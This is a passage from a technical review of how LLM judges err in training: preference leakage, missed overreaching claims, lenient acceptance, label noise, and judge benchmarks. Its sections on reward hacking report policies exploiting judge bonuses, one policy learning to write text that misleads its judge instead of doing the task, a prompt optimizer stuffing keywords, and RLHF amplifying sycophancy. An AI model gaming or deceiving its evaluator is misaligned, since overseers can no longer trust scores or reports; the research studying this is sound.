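In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare these student models. The leakage score is calculated for two teachers and their students. For each student, it measures the percentage by which the win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, and the score is the mean of the two percentages. For example, if GPT-4o's student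 wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, its average is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than that.

The leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage seems to depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ, and GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences. A low score for one pair of models therefore doesn't show that either is impartial.

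The bias shrank as the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data became more distant:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

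The training method also made a large difference. The 23.6% score came from students that imitated whole answers. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned students on human-written data, had each large model label pairs of responses, and trained the students on those labels with DPO. The leakage score was then only 5.2%, so the judge's labels passed on much less of its preferences than its own text did. This result comes from one pair of models, though, and a pipeline that starts with imitation and then adds judge labels from the same model would include both effects.

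When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own student's responses, the judges did about as well as chance. But BERT, a small classifier, told the three students' responses apart 82.4% of the time, so each student had picked up recognizable features from its teacher. To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses while keeping their content. For the GPT and Gemini students, neutralizing the style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. The reductions were smaller for the Llama and Gemini students.

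Li and colleagues also tested remedies on pairs that people had labelled. GPT-4 wrongly chose a response from one of its students 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected one. Adding instructions to the prompt or paraphrasing the responses slightly increased the difference. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6 points. Measuring the bias on separate data and adjusting the judge's scores to compensate reduced it to 7.3 points, the only large improvement.

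Preference leakage is hard to rule out because many developers don't disclose their training data. Even when the judge comes from a different company, one of the models it compares may have been trained on its output. Li and colleagues found that the judge's bias toward such a model grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and that there was no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

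### Changes that the judge misses

All the tests so far check whether the verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. A judge that rated every response 4 out of 5 would pass them all. Chen and colleagues therefore also make changes that should alter the verdict and check whether it does change.

Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on an item $x$, and let $T$ be an edit, so that $Tx$ is the edited item. Some edits preserve the quality that the judge is supposed to measure, and others change it. Chen and colleagues define

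$$S = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(Tx)\big] \;\text{ for edits that preserve it}, \qquad R = \Pr\big[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big] \;\text{ for edits that change it}$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ is its sensitivity. A perfect judge would score 1 on both, and the judge that always answers 4 has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have $S = 0$ and $R = 1$.

How often a judge keeps its verdict after edits that preserve quality doesn't limit how often it switches after edits that change quality, because no edit does both. For any two values $s$ and $r$ between 0 and 1, the proof constructs a judge that keeps its verdict with probability $s$ after the first kind of edit and switches with probability $r$ after the second. Stability in tests of position, length and style therefore can't establish on its own that a judge detects real differences in quality.

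If a judge gives scores, a developer can treat small differences as ties, which raises $S$ and lowers $R$. Chen and colleagues therefore chose a cut-off for each judge that kept $S$ at 0.90 or higher, then compared the judges' sensitivity.

The quality they tested was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, an edit could make the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin broader, by saying that this happens in all basins, or stronger, by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people, who didn't know which version was edited, then decided whether the meaning had changed. Of the 288 edits meant to make a claim broader or stronger, 246 passed this check. Judges from other model families then graded the claims.

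Across seven judges, $S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ averaged 0.319. The judges rarely reacted to harmless edits but missed about two-thirds of the edits that made a claim overreach. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

| Edit | Effect on the claim | Share of edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Broader | 44.5% |
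| Extension to a related domain | Broader | 44.5% |
| Single observation presented as a general property | Broader | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Broader | 29.9% |
| Conditions removed | Stronger | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Stronger | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Stronger | 21.0% |
| Formatting, register or word order changed | None | 2.9–8.4% |

On average, the judges detected 38.3% of the edits that made claims broader and 26.2% of those that made them stronger. All seven judges showed a gap in this direction, though it was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. The difference is only a tendency, because the two groups overlap: judges detected the removal of a condition more often than the widening of a population. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because both kinds of edit changed a claim's length by about the same amount.

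Some judges are probably more sensitive than these. All seven were small or inexpensive models, and the best did far better than the worst. They also graded each claim separately, and a judge may notice more when it sees both versions side by side, as it does when labelling a preference pair. The experiment covers only one quality, but hedges and conditions matter in medical, legal and scientific answers. A judge that overlooks them will treat a careful response and an overconfident one as equally good.

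### Accepting bad outputs

Many judges decide whether a single output is acceptable instead of comparing two. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that these judges tend to accept too many outputs, an error the researchers call agreeableness bias.

Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts had also labelled all the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected about 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

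A judge that accepts most invalid items can still have high overall accuracy because few items are invalid, but it makes a poor filter. If a judge accepts 96% of the valid items and rejects 25% of the invalid ones, the share of invalid items falls only from 7.5% to 6.0%. Moonshot AI and NVIDIA use judges to filter training data, so the quality of their filters depends on how well those judges reject bad items. Rubric scoring is open to the same error because the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, whereas a judge that must choose between two responses can't accept both.

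Using more judges didn't solve the problem. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, and they unanimously caught only 2%. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues instead used a veto, which rejected any feedback that at least four judges called invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

They also used the expert labels to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them. If a share $g$ of a model's outputs is valid, and a judge accepts a share $v^+$ of the valid outputs and rejects a share $v^-$ of the invalid ones, it will accept

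$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

of the outputs. Once $v^+$ and $v^-$ are known, the formula gives $g$. With expert labels for five models, this method estimated the share of valid outputs from a sixth to within 1.2 percentage points. It corrects only the total, though. It can't tell a developer which of the accepted outputs are bad, which is what training requires.

Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but not specific enough. Each legal question had an official answer, while the feedback on student programs had no single correct version to compare it with, which may explain why the errors went in opposite directions.

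### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so it has no basis for rejecting a mistake it would make itself. *No Free Labels* tests this with model answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect, including answers to finance questions from a new benchmark, BFF-Bench. Judges were much less accurate on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves, even when their overall agreement with people was high. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person improved its grading.

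LLM judges can also disagree with human experts in specialist fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, while the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the exam, its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. The test was small and doesn't establish that missing legal knowledge caused the difference.

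The problem is most serious when a policy judges its own outputs, as in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, because the judge and the writer have the same knowledge. Several votes from the same model help only with questions it sometimes gets right. A separate judge helps to the extent that it has knowledge the policy lacks.

### What newer judges do better

Judge models have improved most clearly at recognizing correct answers. The table shows agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench and position bias on MT-Bench for successive models from three developers in Norman and colleagues' study.

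| Judge | Release | κ on JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.309 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.487 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.603 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 0.633 | 0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0.782 | 0.015 |

Accuracy rose with every new version, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the 21 judges, at 0.875. Models from later in 2026 can answer harder questions, so there are probably even fewer questions now that a leading judge can't grade.

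Position bias, by contrast, is low in most leading models but slightly higher in the newer versions of all three families. The missing reasoning may have put GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a disadvantage.

Norman and colleagues also believe that length bias has fallen since 2023, because their figures are about a tenth of those from studies of that period. But in their test, models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B also showed close to zero length bias, so part of the difference may come from how they measured it. Soumik's results show that some judges released since then still favour padded responses.

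There is little sign that newer or more capable judges make the other errors less often. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's own answers and its self-preference, and DeepSeek's model showed almost no self-preference in the March 2025 version of V3 but one of the highest levels in V3.2. Jain and colleagues found that even models that Chatbot Arena users rated highly could be poor at rejecting invalid feedback. A developer that upgrades its judge may therefore get more accurate verdicts but also a bias the old judge didn't have.

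## What do errors in the labels do to the trained model?

Random errors in judge labels mostly make training less efficient. Systematic errors do more damage because training rewards the policy for whatever the judge overrates. Even a bias that changes very few labels can change much of what the policy writes. In controlled experiments, policies trained against biased judges kept earning higher rewards while getting worse at the task. Developers have described only a few such cases in production, and in some of them it isn't clear that the judge caused the problem.

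### Random flips and a constant bonus

In the Bradley–Terry model, the better of two responses wins a comparison with probability $\sigma(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their true rewards. If response A's true reward is 0.5 higher than response B's, a labeller whose only errors come from this randomness prefers A 62% of the time.

Suppose that each label then flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$. A gets the label if the labeller prefers A and the label survives, or if the labeller prefers B and the label flips:

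$$P(\text{label favours A}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta r) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\big) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta r)$$

When 20% of the labels are flipped, the better response, A, still gets 57% of them. A reward model fitted to these labels gives a reward gap of 0.30 instead of 0.50, which is too small but has the right sign. A keeps its majority as long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

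A systematic error works differently. Suppose that the judge never flips a label at random but adds a bonus $b$ to any response with some feature, such as bullet points. If $f(y)$ is 1 for responses with the feature and 0 for the rest, training learns

$$r_{\text{learned}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,f(y)$$

If only B has the feature and the bonus is 0.8, the judge favours B by 0.3, so B gets 57% of the labels. Both kinds of error produce a 57–43 split, but in opposite directions. The labels reverse the order of A and B whenever the bonus exceeds the gap in quality.

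The effect on the policy follows from the solution DPO is based on, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's responses have the feature, each is 0.5 worse than a response without it, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Labels | Share won by the better response | Learned gap | Responses with the feature after training |
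|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 62% | 0.50 | 0.04% |
| 20% random flips | 57% | 0.30 | 0.3% |
| Bonus of 0.8 for the feature | 43% | −0.30 | 51% |

The bonus matters only when exactly one of the two responses has the feature, which is true of 9.5% of pairs in this example. It changes about a fifth of the labels on those pairs, or 2% of all labels. Random flips change ten times as many labels, yet the feature still nearly disappears from the model's responses. With the bonus, the share of responses with the feature rises from 5% to 50%, or to 96% if $\beta$ is halved. Real training usually stops short of this ideal solution, and a reward model can learn the bonus only if enough pairs contain the feature. But the example shows why a judge's overall error rate doesn't reliably predict how much harm its errors will do.

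Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's responses to a prompt that show some behaviour, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $\exp(r/\beta)$ for responses with and without it. Training changes that share by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the responses. In the example with the bonus, $m_1$ is 20.1, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 1.95, which gives a rise of 46 percentage points.

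If the starting policy never shows a behaviour, $p$ is zero and this process can't amplify it. Under light training, a behaviour spreads if its average reward is higher than the alternatives'. Under heavy training, a few responses with extremely high rewards can spread a behaviour even if its average reward is lower. A developer who measures only a judge's average bias could therefore miss the responses that most affect training.

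Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, and assumed human labellers. Their formula depends only on the rewards, so it applies equally when an LLM judge supplies the labels. In their experiments, rewards that favoured one side were common, and the policy's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested.

### How much random error can training absorb?

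Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, work out what random flips cost. For a simplified type of policy with $d$ parameters, trained on $n$ pairs, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

To keep this bound constant at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. Judge labels cost about a cent each, so a developer can often afford the extra pairs.

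The bound holds for a modified DPO loss that corrects for the flips:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary loss on the pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over the random flips, the loss for the correct label has weight $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, which the denominator cancels, and the loss for the wrong label has weight zero. The corrected loss therefore equals the loss on clean labels on average. However, the developer has to know or estimate $\varepsilon$, and the correction doesn't remove bias, because biased errors depend on what the responses contain.

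Experiments confirm that training tolerates a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models reached 80% accuracy on RewardBench when random labels replaced a quarter of the real ones, 76% with half replaced and 72% with three-quarters. Accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, only when every label was random. It fell most on hard comparisons. As the share of random labels rose from a quarter to three-quarters, accuracy dropped from 68% to 55% on the benchmark's difficult chat questions and from 93% to 87% on its ordinary ones.

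Models can also improve when trained on very noisy labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the altered dataset. GPT-5 preferred the trained model to the starting one 62% of the time, and three human annotators preferred it 63% of the time. Two methods that correct for noise reached 68–71% with GPT-5 as the judge. The test had only 100 prompts, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

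Unlike these artificial errors, real ones are spread unevenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. An average flip rate of 20% could mean 10% on three-quarters of the prompts and 50% on the rest. The policy would then learn nothing about quality from the last quarter, however many labels the developer bought. The flip rate itself is also hard to estimate. The same paper estimates that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, while Xu and colleagues reversed 25% of them.

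Majority voting further reduces random error but not bias. If three verdicts are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

### Biases added on purpose

Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe the true reward, so it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better responses or a bias in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to a judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a rubric, then checked it for one chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it found that feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format.

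Wang and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four bonuses on instruction-following tasks and again on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy exploited the bonus, with its total reward rising while its score on the rubric alone stalled or fell. The policy did not pick up phrases of blessing in the instruction-following tasks or the fixed format in the health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced them there by chance too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

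They then compared the policies on HealthBench and on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 43.2 |

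Every policy that exploited a bonus did worse than a policy trained without one. On IFBench, all three biased policies also scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, two of the three still beat the untrained model, so a higher benchmark score than before training doesn't rule out reward hacking.

On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares responses, the policy trained on instruction-following with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would therefore have chosen the policy that was worst at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this second judge may have rewarded the same features as the first.

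The policies began to exploit the bonuses at very different times, from step 68 to step 478. They did so sooner when the feature tended to appear in good responses early in training. In those cases, training on quality made the feature more common before the bonus had much effect. Such biases are also hard to spot at first because the feature does accompany better responses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that the error a policy exploits first depends on both how often the starting policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it. They also found that the judge's overall accuracy predicts exploitation poorly.

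An optimizer can exploit a judge without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the score a judge gave the agent. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer made the agent open every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The score rose, although the passage added nothing of substance. Reinforcement learning also optimizes a policy to raise its score, but over many more steps.

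### When the policy deceives the judge

In reward over-optimization, the reward used in training keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure peaks and then falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2022, before LLM judges were common in training. To avoid collecting large numbers of human labels, they treated one model as the true standard and trained other reward models on its labels. They then trained policies with those reward models and used the first model to score the policies.

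Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with LLM judges. Their standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges learned to score responses immediately, while others learned to reason first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to those of gpt-oss-120b.

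Liu and colleagues then used the rewards from each trained judge to train policies built from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. On 1,000 new prompts, they compared the score from the judge used in training with the score from gpt-oss-120b.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge over-optimized its judge's score and showed severe reward hacking by the end. Most eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, while their score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking and allowed a higher peak in the gpt-oss-120b score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Neither did penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model, or giving the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt.

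With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose together, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By these scores alone, the judges had solved the problem.

But when Liu and colleagues read the responses of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that misled a judge about the task and the quality of the response. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected did this. They changed gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to counter the strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the responses high scores.

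The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's responses with those of a baseline model. On its creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, close to two much more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The Qwen policies trained with the scoring judges didn't reach the same level, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

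Liu and colleagues used no human standard. When the judge didn't reason, "reward hacking" therefore means that the policy moved away from gpt-oss-120b's preferences, which are not necessarily a user's. When the judge did reason, gpt-oss-120b itself failed as a standard, and this became clear only from reading the responses. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn to deceive a judge much larger than itself, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge safe to train against.

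The reasoning judges may have inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its preferences. When Liu and colleagues skipped the step in which judges imitated its reasoning, the policies reverted to ordinary reward hacking, scoring high with the training judge and low with gpt-oss-120b. The judges trained without this step still agreed with gpt-oss-120b fairly well, with an α of 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.89 when the step was included. A response that gets an undeserved high score from a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b would be more likely to get one from gpt-oss-120b too. The same problem could affect developers that train a judge on a stronger model's verdicts and then use the stronger model to check the results.

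More reasoning helped by the experiment's standard. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens before scoring led to worse reward hacking than judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote about 1,000 did better than both. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b was a weaker guide to how well a judge would work in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with it slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did.

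### Relabelling the same pairs

These experiments used live scores, whereas *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested stored judge labels. It kept the pairs the same and changed only who or what labelled them. The hardest pairs came from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better on the surface. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with the human labels on 53% of these pairs, which is close to chance.

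Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the pairs again with a probe, a very small classifier that takes the judge's internal activations as input instead of its final verdict. They trained the probe on a set of human labels and left the judge unchanged. They then used DPO to train small policies on the judge's verdicts, on the probe's labels and on the human labels, and measured each policy's accuracy against human labels on held-out pairs.

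| Pairs | Judge | Policy size | Trained on verdicts | Trained on probe labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | Qwen 7B | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 9B | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen 7B | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

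In the top row, near-random labels produced a policy no better than a coin toss. The test set had only 80 pairs, so 0.463 isn't reliably below 0.5. The probe's labels closed about 90% of the gap between the verdicts and the human labels, an improvement too large to attribute to chance.

It is less clear what the policy learned from the probe. The shorter response is usually the better one in this part of LLMBar, and a classifier that uses only length agrees with the human labels 80% of the time. A policy could therefore reach 0.787 by learning to prefer short responses, which would be useless elsewhere. Mukherjee and Sitaram checked for this in the probes but not in the trained policies. Across 50 judges, removing the influence of length and eight other surface features lowered the probes' average accuracy from 0.758 to 0.610, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.500. So the judges'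 activations contain some information about quality that is missing from their verdicts, but length accounts for much of the apparent gain.

On RewardBench 2, training on the judge's verdicts already produced good policies, and the probe added 1 to 3 points. Repeating the bottom row's experiment showed no difference. The same judge's errors can therefore ruin training on one set of pairs and have little effect on another. LLMBar's adversarial pairs are deliberately extreme, but a policy that learns to produce attractive, empty responses would create similar pairs for its own judge.

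### Production cases

The clearest published case of judge error in a production pipeline comes from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on its reasoning model, says that the company's generative reward models rated longer outputs above potentially better short ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. MiniMax tested for this bias and tried to correct it before training, but the policy often learned to write longer outputs anyway. The company therefore tracked length throughout reinforcement learning and adjusted the process when outputs grew without any gain in task success. NVIDIA similarly reports that policies exploited weaker reward models, but it doesn't name a particular bias.

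OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case in more detail. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is almost 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

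OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored outputs with the creature words higher than outputs for the same task without them. This resembles the constant bonus in the Bradley–Terry example. OpenAI doesn't say what produced the reward. It was probably a model, since a program could hardly score playfulness, but it may not have been an LLM judge.

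Even if it was a judge, its individual scores may have been reasonable, since a creature metaphor is playful and one goblin in one response does no harm. The problem became visible only across many responses, and a judge that scores each response separately cannot detect that the policy is repeating the same metaphor.

The habit then spread through other parts of the training pipeline. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs also became fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many examples with these words in the data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than its predecessor did, because its training started before OpenAI found the cause. Correcting a judge therefore doesn't undo the effects of its earlier labels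 if the outputs they encouraged remain in the training data.

Some well-known failures have causes other than label errors. Shapira and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI attributed a decline in its models' behaviour to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. Labels that accurately record what people liked at the time can still train a worse assistant if the developer gives them too much weight, and a more accurate judge wouldn't fix that.

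To attribute a problem to a judge, a developer has to show that the judge favours a feature when quality is equal, and that the policy adopted the feature because of that reward. OpenAI partly showed the first by comparing outputs for the same task, and the second by tracking the words during training. Few developers publish either kind of evidence, so the small number of known cases is probably a poor guide to how often judges cause such problems. Goblins were also unusually easy to notice. If a reward favoured confident phrasing to the same degree, that phrasing could spread just as far without prompting anyone to investigate.

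## Do the benchmarks used to choose judges test the right thing?

The benchmarks only partly test the right thing. A low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a judge, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the judge will train a good model. On several public benchmarks, a simple program that ignores what the responses mean can beat chance by a clear margin. Both problems matter because developers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that a judge is good. DeepSeek, for example, used RewardBench scores to show that voting made DeepSeek-V3 a better judge.

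### Four benchmarks and their correct answers

The best-known benchmarks all report ranking accuracy. Each item has a prompt $x$, a correct response $y^+$ and $K$ worse ones, and the judge gets the point if it scores the correct response above all the others:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[r(x,y^+) > \max_{k}\, r(x,y_k^-)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of items, $r$ is the judge's score, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The benchmarks differ mainly in how they decide which response is correct.

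*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of responses, mostly from existing datasets. Nearly half test reasoning by pairing correct code with buggy code, or a reference solution in mathematics with a model's wrong one. Another 740 test safety, where the correct response is sometimes a refusal and sometimes an answer to a harmless question that contains an alarming word. The labels for the 814 chat pairs rest on weaker evidence. In about half of these pairs, the "correct" response came from the stronger of two models or was rated higher by the LLM judge in MT-Bench, although people verified the labels.

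*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by offering four responses, only one of them correct, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from real users and hadn't appeared in earlier benchmarks. Programs check whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, and people verified every mathematics and safety item. For the 475 factuality items, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided which responses were accurate. The researchers spot-checked the results and dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. LLM judges therefore supplied the correct answers for about a quarter of the benchmark, and a judge that answered correctly would be marked wrong on any item where both models had made the same mistake.

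RewardBench 2 also has 102 items with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." To do well, a judge must score every right answer above every wrong one, with a bigger gap between right and wrong than among the right answers. This checks for arbitrary preferences among right answers, which a policy could pick up in training. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on RewardBench 2 but leaves these items out because its judges have to pick a single best response.

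*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is built from difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times. When only some of its answers were right, the benchmark paired a correct response with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs. Because both responses come from the same model, their style reveals little about which is correct. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a wrong answer. A judge that guessed at random for every verdict would therefore score 25% instead of 50%, and a low score can reflect position bias as well as poor reasoning.

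*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on responses from 20 models. The other takes 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers and gives 32 responses to each, all from the same model. The judge picks the response it scores highest from a growing pool of these responses. With a good judge, the pick should improve as the pool grows. On the coding prompts, many reward models' picks got worse after a certain point, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad response that the judge scores highly. PPE can therefore give an early sign of reward over-optimization with little compute.

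### Current scores

The two older accuracy tests no longer distinguish well between the strongest judges. The best reward model already scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024. Tan and colleagues report scores of up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, and suspect that reward models had trained on the same data.

JudgeBench was much harder for models at first. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and OpenAI's o3-mini later reached 80.9%. In 2026, Norman and colleagues measured a κ for Claude Opus 4.6 that corresponds to about 94% agreement if chance agreement is 50%.

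The best score on RewardBench 2 in mid-2025 was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only eight billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Scores were lowest on precise instructions, where Claude Opus 4 picked the right response only 41.9% of the time. Models from 2026 probably do much better.

Scores on PPE's human votes are lower. The best result in 2024 was 68.6%, from several judges combined. People often disagree about such responses, so even an excellent judge would score well below 100%.

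### How far surface cues go

Chen and colleagues measured how much of a label set a program can reproduce from surface features alone, such as the number of tokens, short character sequences, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. They fitted predictors to part of each set and tested them on the rest, where guessing would score 50%.

| Label set | Basis of the labels | Pairs | Labels reproduced |
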